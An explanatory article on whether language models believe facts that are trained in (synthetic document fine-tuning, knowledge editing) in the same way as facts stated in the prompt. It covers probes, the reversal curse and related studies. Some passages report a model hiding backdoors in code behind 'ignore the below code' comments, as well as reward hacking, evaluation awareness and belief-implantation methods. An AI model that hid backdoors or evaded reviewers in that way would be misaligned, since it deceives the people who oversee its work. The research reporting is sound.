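# Do language models believe the same things when facts are trained in as when they are stated in context?

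## What it means for a language model to believe a fact

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People can give a model a fact in three main ways: by stating it in the text the model reads before answering, by directly calculating changes to selected numbers inside the model, or by training the model on documents that treat the fact as true. Researchers who compare these methods mostly use false claims, because a model that repeats one very probably got it from the experiment and not from its original training.

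Ordinary recipes bake a cake at about 350 °F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of convincing Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a freely downloadable chat model from Meta, that professionals use 450 °F, along with frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. First, they put the claim in a system prompt, the standing text that a chat model receives before the user's question. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 versions meant to be as convincing as possible and kept the most effective one. Second, they used knowledge editing in the narrow sense, a calculated change that redirects the model from "350F" to "450F" when the subject is the best temperature for a cake. Third, they trained the model further on thousands of machine-written articles, textbook pages and similar documents, all of which presented 450 °F as correct.

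When any of these works, the model answers "450 °F" to a direct question, but that is only weak evidence that it believes the answer. It could give the same answer because it is following the system prompt, because the question triggers a stock phrase, because it is playing along, or because the number now has the same standing in the model as the boiling point of water. To tell these apart, we need to know a little about how language models work, and then what believing a fact involves beyond giving the right answer.

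### Weights, context and training

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model generates text. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network updates each vector separately. The model uses the last token's vector from the final layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next, giving "Louisiana" a much higher probability than "banana". To produce any answer, software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the whole process.

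The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns text into probabilities. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay fixed. The context is the text the model has when it answers, including any system prompt. The activations, which are the vectors the model computes as it processes that text, depend on both. A system prompt therefore affects only one conversation, while a change to the weights affects all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same distinction when they consider how a model's beliefs could change over time. Training can alter the weights, or the model can pick something up from the prompt and keep it only for that conversation.

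In pretraining, developers show the model enormous amounts of text and, at each token, nudge the weights so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. Written out, training lowers the sum

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. Nothing in the formula mentions truth. If a model has picked up the usual temperature for a cake, it has done so because 350 is the number that tends to come next in recipes. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of texts. The fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant usually draws on human ratings of its answers as well.

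Fine-tuning every weight of a 70-billion-parameter model is expensive, so many of these experiments use low-rank adapters, or LoRA. The original weight matrix $W$ stays frozen, and training learns only a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. The rank $r$ limits how complicated the correction can be. If $W$ is a square matrix with 8,192 rows, it holds about 67 million numbers, while a rank-64 adapter holds about one million. Slocum and colleagues normally use rank 64. Rank 1, the smallest possible, also implanted beliefs well when they trained for ten passes over the documents instead of one, so adding a belief apparently takes very few adapter parameters.

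### The recipe for training a fact in

The training method behind most of this work is synthetic document fine-tuning, or SDF: fine-tuning on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the pipeline at the AI company Anthropic, and Slocum and colleagues run it roughly like this:

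1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim holds, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. A bare claim leaves too much open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, would the year have a different length, or does something else keep it the same?
2. Have a language model list the types of document in which the claim might come up, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks.
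3. Have it expand each type into specific document ideas.
4. Have it write full documents from the ideas, about 500 tokens each.
5. Have it criticise and revise every draft.
6. Put the tag "<DOCTAG>" in front of each of 40,000 finished documents and mix them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
7. Fine-tune a chat model on the mixture with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, through a low-rank adapter.

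The branching in the middle steps quickly produces a lot of text. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which adapts the same pipeline, starts from 11 key facts, with 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. The generator then wrote between one and ten documents per idea. Slocum and colleagues could generate 40,000 documents for the cake fact, about 20 million tokens, for about $80. When they trained on paraphrases of the universe context instead of such varied documents, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse at applying the fact elsewhere.

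Wang and colleagues originally reported that the revision step drastically increased belief. They then found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision gives a more modest benefit. Agreeing with the universe context and stating the claim plainly seem to matter much more than making the documents look realistic.

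The tag and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the implanted fact where it is irrelevant. If every training document concerns that fact, the model can lower its loss by expecting the subject everywhere. A model trained to believe that the ALS drug Relyvrio was approved easily might then mention Relyvrio when giving advice about a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in web pages weakens this tendency, and the tag lets the model learn to expect the subject when the tag is present. The researchers mask the tag during training by leaving its tokens out of the sum $L$, so the model conditions on the tag but does not learn to produce it. Since users never type "<DOCTAG>", the model mostly does not raise the subject unprompted.

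Slocum and colleagues checked and found that models still believed the implanted facts. Training could instead have tied the facts themselves to the tag, along with the habit of mentioning them. Others have since used nearly the same recipe. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of reward hacking (models exploiting flaws in the scoring of their tasks), keeps the equal share of web text, the rank-64 adapter and the masked tag.

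### Stating, using, defending

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief in people as "the attitude we have when we regard something as true" and adds that states count as beliefs largely because of their role in producing action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes belief as an attitude to a proposition, such as the one that "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" both express. A model that answers 450 °F to one English phrasing of a question and 350 °F to its Spanish translation therefore has at best a habit of responding to a particular sentence, rather than a belief in the proposition.

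Wang and colleagues give a testable definition of believing a fact: "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts". Slocum and colleagues add a measure called belief depth, which is how closely a model treats an implanted fact like one it learned in its original training. Under these two definitions combined, a model believes a claim to the degree that it states the claim, reasons from it, keeps to it when challenged and represents it internally as true.

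Testing whether the model states the claim is easy, because the researchers can ask it what temperature bakers use. To test whether it uses the claim, they leave the temperature out of the question. They ask for the control code of a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, or a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To test whether the model defends the claim, they tell it that someone has just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles, or they have a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Testing representation requires examining the model's activations and takes more explanation.

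A model can use a claim without endorsing it. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the false claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code". When a system prompt then told the model to hide backdoors in its code, it sometimes added such comments. But when shown a true and a false account of reviewers' habits side by side, the same model almost always picked the true one. Stating the claim in the system prompt, without training on it, also led the model to use the comments, so in this case use did not distinguish a claim trained in from one stated in context.

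It is hard to tell whether a model believes a fact or is only pretending to. Slocum and colleagues gave a model the universe context and told it to pretend that everything in it was true. The model did well on open questions and multiple choice, so neither test can separate belief from pretence. It did poorly when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas most trained-in facts survived that instruction. Challenging the model is therefore a better test, but an imperfect one, because a model told firmly enough to stay in role will also defend the facts it is pretending to believe.

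Training a model to pretend that a fact is true does not automatically make it believe the fact, either. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned a model on chats whose system prompt labelled the facts as false and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model stated the truth again, although training on comparable chats without the instruction does implant the fact. They guess that the training changed some role-playing part of the model but not its ordinary truthful character.

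A model may also go along with a claim only to cooperate. One of the test tasks asks for improvements to a trading program and mentions in passing that retail traders seem to cluster their orders around certain price levels. This remark is close to the implanted claim that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, but an answer that goes along with it shows only that the model accepts a premise for the sake of the task. The judge, another language model, is therefore told to look for specific knowledge that the task did not supply, and to mark the answer "ambiguous" when in doubt. The trained model supplies such knowledge by citing 2018 research by Dr Elena Marconi, a fictional researcher from the universe context. But the prompted model cites her too, because it has just read about her in its system prompt. This makes it much harder for the check to detect a model that is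 only going along with its system prompt than one that is only going along with the user.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, close this gap by not counting an answer as belief if it names the prompt as its source, with a phrase like "the provided facts say". By this stricter rule, an unmodified model scores close to zero in most of their tests, because it nearly always cites the prompt when it goes along with a fact stated there.

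The rule is arguably too strict, since someone who says "the recipe card gives 450" may trust the card completely. But it does test whether a fact has become background knowledge, with no source attached, which is useful when comparing a prompt with training. As Sutradhar and Roger point out, once training rewards a model for not mentioning its source, the omission is no longer good evidence of this.

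### Whether a model can have beliefs at all

The belief-depth tests rely, at least provisionally, on a particular view of belief. One of their inspirations is *The Intentional Stance*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well. This view doesn't require finding anything further inside the system. In the cake example, the hypothesis that the model takes 450 °F to be true has to predict its recipes, oven code and replies to objections better than the main rival hypothesis, that the model takes 350 °F to be true and is doing what the prompt asks. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until someone tells the model it can stop following the prompt or argues with it, which is why the tests include so much arguing.

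Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can show what a language model believes. Economists can infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept, but a model cannot collect winnings and might not care about them. However, researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which is not possible with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a pattern in the activations by which the model marks a sentence as true or false, and they set four standards for this marker. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that strong belief in "Paris is in France" goes with strong disbelief in the negation. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and cakes. Finally, the model should use it when working out what to write.

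When the belief under study is false, researchers can establish the marker's accuracy on ordinary facts and then apply the marker to the implanted fact. This approach depends heavily on uniformity, for which the evidence is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction that separated true from false statements about cities changed when the statements contained a negation.

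Some philosophers and computer scientists reject the use of words like "knows" and "believes" for language models. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that such words lead people to see these systems as more human than they are. He also argues that a bare language model does not really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with how the model reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans still track the truth about many things.

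Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a more radical objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that literal meaning requires a certain kind of intention, which language models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, a model does not even state that cakes bake at 450 °F, let alone believe it. Goldstein and Levinstein defend the opposite view against several sceptical challenges, including the question of how a system that receives only text could understand anything about the outside world.

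We can compare prompted, edited and trained models without settling whether they really have beliefs. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that interpretivists (philosophers in Dennett's line) define belief the same way, but Chalmers stipulates the definition rather than offering it as a theory of what belief is. Even a sceptic can check whether a model writes 450 into the oven code and whether it backs down in an argument. If the models differ on those points, they do so whether or not we call the pattern belief. The sceptic does have a point about the term "deep belief", which in this research means that an implanted fact behaves like a fact from original training, not that the model holds it with conviction.

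### How a truth probe works, and what else it might be reading

A truth probe is a small classifier, separate from the language model, that takes the model's activations as input and never receives the words themselves. To train one, researchers collect statements whose truth they know, run each through the model and record the activation vector $h$ at one layer, usually at the last token. Then they look for a direction that separates the true statements from the false. Logistic regression, the usual choice, fits

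$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where training picks the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ to match the known labels. A simpler version takes $w$ to be the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.

Slocum and colleagues train their probe at layer 35 of Llama on 200 statements unrelated to baking. Each statement describes an entity, such as a Colombian airline, and assigns it to a right or wrong category ("company" or "plant"). Wang and colleagues, working with Claude 3.5 Haiku, used the simpler version with 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between English and Spanish. They then checked that the probe also worked on statements about cities and about which of two numbers is larger, where its accuracy averaged 0.95. To test the cake claim, one appends each answer in turn to a two-choice question about oven temperature and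 scores both versions with the probe. Slocum and colleagues count a success when the probe classifies 450 °F as true and 350 °F as false, the reverse of the truth.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating the score as an estimate, drawn from the model's representations, of how much support a statement has, rather than as a direct measurement of the model's degree of belief.

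Training a probe on statements labeled true or false doesn't guarantee that it will detect truth. In any usable collection of statements, the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and widely believed, so the probe may detect those properties instead. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a failure in earlier probes by Azaria and Mitchell, whose training statements contained no negations. The probes classified common facts with over 80% accuracy, but on sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which is roughly chance.

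More recent work still leaves doubt about whether truth probes measure belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses truth probes that generalise well to other datasets, but warns that they may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested two-label probes on statements that were neither true nor false, and the probes often confidently classified them as one or the other. This matters for implanted facts about recent events, because the model may have had no view on them beforehand. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is more encouraging because its probes generalised widely, but it also disputes the assumption that every model has a consistent truth direction.

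The worry that a probe measures likelihood or coherence instead of belief is greater for implanted facts. Training on forty thousand documents that give 450 degrees as the temperature for baking cake makes that claim more likely and ties it to everything else the model has learned about baking. A persuasive system prompt does something similar for one conversation. A probe that tracks likelihood or coherence would score the claim higher in both cases, whether or not the model believed it. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, standard probes scored most prompted facts as true, although the same prompted models often gave up those facts in an argument. Probe results alone can't show whether the prompt changed what the model represents as true, though not very firmly, or the probe was measuring something else.

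Intervention helps a little in showing whether a model uses the representation a probe has found. Herrmann and Levinstein describe how Marks and Tegmark changed the supposed truth representation while a model was judging whether a statement was true. If such changes reliably spoil the judgment, the model was using that representation. The test is simple for grammar, where switching the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make "is" more likely than "are" as the next word. It is much less clear what should change for belief, because a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive both do better with accurate beliefs but write different things.

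## What a model infers from a stated fact and from a trained fact

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. Language models can do the same when the sentence is in their context, but often can't when it was only in their training data. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning experiments that test recall (answering a direct question about a fact) separately from use (drawing a further conclusion from it).

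### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on short sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some celebrities appeared only with the name first, and others only with the description first. Each group had 30 facts, and each fact had 30 paraphrases in the same order. The team then asked about every celebrity in both directions, using wordings that weren't in the training set.

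| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly an artefact of requiring an exact match, because a long description is harder to match than a name. The zeros are more robust. Training could make the correct name more likely without making it the model's output, so the team also compared its probability with that of a random name from the training set. They detected no difference at any model size. A training set of 40,000 documents, a question-and-answer format, and extra celebrities who appeared in both orders didn't help either.

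When the statement appeared in the prompt just before the question, GPT-3 reversed it almost every time. Even the smallest version scored 100% in one direction and about 97% in the other. This is an easy test, with one relevant statement and three worked examples, but it shows that the models can reverse a statement given in the prompt.

The team also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. Given the celebrity, it named the parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This result is more tentative because the researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training data and could only guess that it states these relationships mostly in one order.

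Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation based on the training loss. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A. The update may do this by storing information about B in the model's representation of A. But the model never has to predict A from B in this sentence, so the loss does not reward storing information about A in its representation of B.

A different training objective reduces the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in blanks, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. Those models did far better on reversals. So the curse comes from ordinary next-token training,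 and a model can avoid it without a new kind of memory.

### The same material by both routes

Berglund and colleagues put a single fact in the prompt but trained on thousands of sentences, so their comparison was uneven. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tried to give the model the same information both ways. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on the whole training set or pasted the set into the model's context, then asked the same questions. For the largest datasets, though, they pasted in only a random eighth of the documents, because the documents overlapped a good deal and very long contexts made the model perform worse.

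Most of the facts use nonsense words, so they can't have been in the model's pretraining data. The team computed the probability the model assigned to each of several candidate answers, without showing it the list, and took the most probable one as its answer.

The first test used Berglund's descriptions of celebrities. With all the training sentences in context, Gemini reversed them almost perfectly, naming the celebrity when given the description. After fine-tuning it scored close to zero, while the model without fine-tuning scored near chance. Fine-tuning lowered the score because some celebrities appear in the training set in both orders, name first and description first, so their names had been correct completions during training. The fine-tuned model always chose those names, whatever the description. Its score therefore reflects a bias towards familiar completions as well as a missing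 inference.

A simpler test used 100 comparisons. From a statement such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. The model again did better when the statements were in context than when it was trained on them, but the difference was smaller. The team suspected that the nonsense words were the reason, so they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense too, and performance in context dropped significantly. Unfamiliar words apparently make it harder for a model to use a long context, so experiments with invented vocabulary may understate how well models use facts stated in context.

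The syllogism set has 69 examples, each with two premises. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp, choosing from six possible statements about troff and yomp. The model did better than chance after fine-tuning on the premises, and much better with the premises in context. Lampinen and colleagues think the fine-tuning result could be mere association. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may give a high probability to "All X include Z" because the words go together. That association gives a valid conclusion for this form of syllogism, but not for most others, such as those where "some" replaces "all".

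The richest dataset is a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, copied from the real world with every noun, verb and adjective replaced. Dogs become "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The facts are spread over 2,200 short encyclopedia-style articles, with some question-and-answer examples mixed in. There were four kinds of test question:

- Rephrasings of a trained fact, in the same direction. Context was somewhat better than fine-tuning even here.
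- Reversals, such as going from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds". Context was clearly better.
- Syllogisms, such as concluding that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. Context was again clearly better.
- Held-out categories, where the training set gives only the parent category and the model must infer everything else. Both routes did poorly, and context helped very little.

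Fine-tuned models partly reversed the relations in this hierarchy, scoring above chance, which they never did with the isolated celebrities. This is probably because other facts in the hierarchy support the reversed conclusion. If the articles say that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the model has a second way to connect "eagle" to "bird", at least by association. The reversal curse in its pure form applies to a fact that stands alone, so it may be weaker in synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which surrounds a claim with supporting detail.

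Results on the held-out categories show that a model can fail to draw an inference even when all the premises are in its context. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, stating the facts in context worked less well than fine-tuning on some of the tests, including syllogisms. The advantage of context depends on how well the model can use it.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning works better if a language model first reads the training documents in its context and writes down what follows from them. They used one prompt for rephrasing and reversing single sentences, and another for linking a document to all the others. They then added these inferences to the training set before fine-tuning. This improved the results throughout, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than the model given all the training documents in context.

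The remedy works because a model draws the inference earlier, while reading the facts in context, and training then stores the conclusion as one more fact. A model that answers "abmes include gruds" after such training may not have inferred it, because that sentence, or something close to it, was in its training data. This matters a lot to anyone testing whether a model believes a fact, though hardly at all to a developer who wants correct answers.

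### Invented news

People mostly want to teach models facts such as election results and software updates, not the nonsense words that make for clean experiments. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented but plausible news items, 15 each in mathematics, coding, discoveries, records and world events. Each item has five multiple-choice questions, 375 in all, which are hard to answer correctly without taking the news into account.

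In one item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x + y) \cdot y$, and the question is what the addiplication of 3 and 4 is (the answer is 28). In another, the programming library numpy now accepts "dim" as another name for "axis", and the question is what a piece of code that uses "dim" will print. In a third, an astrophysicist has detected an alien signal in Morse code, and the question is whether we are alone in the universe.

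The team tested Qwen2.5 models, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest struggled even when the news was in context. Models with at least 3 billion parameters mostly answered well when the news was in context, and badly after fine-tuning on the news alone. That fine-tuning was a weak form of training, though, because the model saw the same sentence repeatedly, with slightly different openings such as "Sure!" and "Here is some news".

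Park and colleagues then had each model write its own training data with the news in context. They compared paraphrases, implications, and question-answer pairs. For the pairs, the model wrote questions about the news and answered them in a separate conversation that contained the news. The researchers then trained the model without the news in context, which makes this a simple form of context distillation (training a model to answer without a text as it would with the text).

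Training on question-answer pairs worked best. In mathematics and coding, it brought the larger models almost to the level they reached with the news in context, but they still lagged in the other three subjects. In the team's training curves for the 14-billion-parameter model, paraphrases of the news barely helped the model learn what follows from it, which fits what Slocum and colleagues found about paraphrases.

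The team also trained every model on pairs written by each of the others. Results were good only when both the model being trained and the model writing the data were capable enough. A strong model could learn more from a weak model's data than the weak model itself did, but the smallest models did poorly even with very good data.

Two of the results concern how the routes interfere with each other. In the first, the team took the same question-answer pairs and put the news at the start of each training conversation. One might expect this to help, but the models learned almost nothing. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. It follows from how training works. For the correct next token, with probability $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is

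$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1,$$

where $z$ is the score that the model turns into a probability. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 without the news and 0.95 with it. (These numbers are made up for illustration.) Adding the news to the training conversation then shrinks the push towards that answer from 0.75 to 0.05. The model can already read the answer off its context, so the weights barely change.

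This is a problem for anyone training on ordinary documents, because textbooks and papers tend to state a fact before using it. Lampinen and colleagues seem to have run into the same problem. When their documents contained several versions of one fact, splitting the documents into single sentences made fine-tuning work better, and they suspect that the earlier versions had made the later ones too easy to predict. Without the added inferences, however, splitting the documents sometimes made fine-tuning work worse.

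Training a fact into a model can also make the model worse at using that fact when it's stated in the prompt. As a 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions about world events without the news, it got worse at answering them with the news in its prompt. Park and colleagues saw this "curse of overexposure" in most but not all of their training runs, and longer training often undid it. They guess that heavy exposure damages the part of the model that reads facts from context, but they couldn't isolate the cause.

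### Recalled but not used

A model can recall a trained fact yet fail to use it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (July 2026), Dai, Rao and colleagues argue that the model has stored the fact, but that it doesn't reach the part of the computation that needs it. Another possible explanation is that training stores only a link from question to answer, leaving nothing else for the model to use.

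They took facts from a biomedical database and checked that the models didn't know them, with at most 4.9% of direct questions answered correctly before training. Then they fine-tuned the models only on direct questions, such as which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question, which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo, requires combining the two facts. The models never trained on questions of this form.

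They describe the resulting "Knowing–Using Gap" with two numbers. Let $A_{\text{mem}}(t)$ be the model's accuracy on direct questions after $t$ epochs (passes over the training data), and let $A_{\text{gen}}(t;\mathcal{T})$ be its accuracy on a task $\mathcal{T}$ that requires using the facts. If training ends at $T_{\max}$, the accuracy gap is

$$\Delta A(\mathcal{T}) = A_{\text{mem}}(T_{\max}) - A_{\text{gen}}(T_{\max};\mathcal{T}).$$

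The time lag compares when recall and use become reliable:

$$T_{\text{gen}}(\mathcal{T}) = \min\{t : A_{\text{gen}}(t';\mathcal{T}) = 1 \text{ for all } t' \in [t, t+w]\},$$

$$\Delta T(\mathcal{T}) = T_{\text{gen}}(\mathcal{T}) - T_{\text{mem}}.$$

Here $T_{\text{mem}}$ is the first epoch at which the model recalls all the injected facts. The window $w$ keeps a single lucky answer from counting, and in practice the researchers require ten correct epochs in a row. To measure the lag, they train a fresh copy of the model for each test question, using only the facts needed to answer it. With low-rank adapters, Qwen2.5-3B took an average of 10.9 epochs to memorise the facts and 16.9 to use them, a lag of six epochs. This average excludes the questions the model never learned to answer. Most questions fell into that group, as the model got only 32% of all questions right after 30 epochs. Fine-tuning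 all the weights raised accuracy to 61% and shortened the lag to about two epochs.

The gap is wider when a model learns many facts at once. After training on 1,000 biomedical facts, Qwen-2.5-7B recalled them with an accuracy of 0.996 but answered only 0.124 of the two-step questions. So

$$\Delta A = 0.996 - 0.124 = 0.872.$$

On another task, the model had to find an entity that two facts share, such as the protein that carries two given drugs. It scored 0.774, but this task is much easier to get right by accident, because the model had already been trained to give the shared protein as the answer to both direct questions.

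To find out whether the missing information is somewhere in the model, Dai and colleagues use a method they call self-patching. It works like this:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a two-step question and save the activation vectors at the tokens that name the starting entity (here, "embryo"), after every layer.
2. Pick a source layer and a target layer.
3. Run the same question again. When the computation reaches the target layer, replace the vectors at those tokens with the ones saved from the source layer.
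4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check the answer.
5. Repeat for every pair of layers, which gives a square grid of results. On the diagonal, source and target are the same, so those cells show the model without any patching.

The patch only moves a vector from one layer to another, so it adds nothing new to the model. If patching between some pair of layers turns a wrong answer into a right one, the vector at the source layer contained something useful that the target layer would otherwise have lacked.

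Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 two-step questions rose from 12.4% to 50.4%, closing about 44% of the gap between how accurately it recalls facts and how accurately it uses them.

The grids also change during training. Before a model has memorised the facts, no patch helps. Around the time it can recall them, patching between certain pairs of layers starts to produce the right answer, though the unpatched model still fails. Of 43 single-question runs in which Qwen-2.5-7B eventually learned to answer, 63% had a patch that fully restored the answer at the moment of memorisation, while the unpatched model was right in 5%. As training continues, the region of the grid where patching works grows, and when it reaches the diagonal, the model can answer unaided. In other runs the region stops growing before it gets there, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the vanishing loss. Once the model gives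 the direct answers with near certainty, $p - 1$ is close to zero and further training barely changes the model.

The most effective patches copy vectors from early or late layers into middle layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the fact available in places that suffice for direct recall, while two-step reasoning happens in the middle of the model. Layers run in order, so if a model computes "IGFBP3" only near the end, the middle layers have already run and can't use it to retrieve the drug.

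Several controls suggest that the vectors carry the fact itself. In one set of runs that had memorised the facts but never learned to use them, patching at the entity's tokens fixed 64% of failures, compared with 14% for patching at a random position. Vectors from an unrelated question raised accuracy only to 0.194. In Qwen2.5-3B, vectors saved while the model processed the direct question worked in much the same pairs of layers as vectors from the two-step question.

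But the 0.504 is an oracle result, meaning that the test counts a question as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer. Finding that pair requires knowing the answer, so no one could run the model this way and get 50% of new questions right. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so the test covers 1,296 pairs, while the control with unrelated vectors keeps source and target at the same layer and covers only 36. Some of the difference between the two scores could be luck.

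Patching a vector from a late layer into a middle layer sends it through the later part of the model twice, so the patch adds computation as well as moving information. These patches may work just because the model needed more steps, which weakens the claim that a late layer "stores" the fact. Extra computation can't explain why patches from early to middle layers work, since those skip computation. Self-patching also shows only where a fact appears in the activations while the model processes a question, not which weights hold it.

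A change to training gives more convincing evidence that the location of the information matters. Dai and colleagues fixed one pair of layers per model and added a loss term that pulls the entity's vector in a middle layer towards its vector in a later one. Without any patching at test time, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 0.096 to 0.187. Applying the same term to the tokens just before the entity had no effect. Even with the improvement, the model recalled nearly every fact but answered fewer than a fifth of the two-step questions correctly.

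A simpler intervention helped the larger model more. When asked to reason in two written steps, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.390, achieving 70% of the oracle's gain without an answer key. Once the model has written "IGFBP3", that fact is in its context, and the model can use it like any other stated fact. The smallest model gained much less, improving from 0.078 to 0.132. All of these models are small by current standards. In models that habitually write out their reasoning, much of the gap may close in the same way, provided they recall the fact while reasoning.

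### Rules that no single document states

So far, models have usually been better at drawing conclusions from facts stated in context than from facts trained in. But in all these tests, each fact is stated outright and the model has to draw a conclusion from one or two of them. Training can work better than context when the "fact" is a pattern spread across thousands of examples.

Language models can draw conclusions from facts that were in their training data but are not in the context, which is called out-of-context reasoning. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on distances and directions between a mystery place, "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 km away. No document said that City 50337 was Paris. When asked to name the city, the model was right 56% of the time on average across five mystery cities. It could also answer questions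 about the country and the local food.

In other tasks, each training example showed the model only one coin flip or one input-output pair from a hidden function. After training on pairs from $x + 14$, for example, the model could often write down the function. It could also compute inverses, even though the input had always come before the output in training. This is compatible with the reversal curse, because the model already knew how to invert an addition, whereas it couldn't work out an invented director's name from a film title.

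When Treutlein and colleagues put the training examples in GPT-3.5's context instead of training on them, it did worse on every task and essentially failed on cities and coins. As they point out, this comparison is unfair to context in several ways. They chose tasks to show off what training could do. The context held at most 200 examples, against thousands in training, though going from 10 to 200 made little difference. The model also wasn't allowed to reason in writing about the examples. GPT-4 did better in context than GPT-3.5. A current model that could write out its work would probably locate a city from 200 distances fairly easily, since the problem is geometric. These limitations don't affect the finding that training can lead a model to put together a fact that no document states, and then state it.

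Later work found the same ability in more worrying cases. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that a model fine-tuned on insecure code may say "The code I write is insecure". Training a model to give 19th-century bird names can also make it act in general as if it lived in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which models learned more from sources that the rest of the training data had shown to be reliable. A model can therefore learn many things from training that nobody meant to teach it, even while it fails to infer "B is A" from "A is B".

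### New examples of an old pattern

Studies that compare fine-tuning with context often disagree, partly because of uneven set-ups, with different models or amounts of data. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove these differences by having models learn artificial languages. Grammar rules generate strings of symbols, such as digits. The model gets some of these strings, either as training data or in its context, and no instructions.

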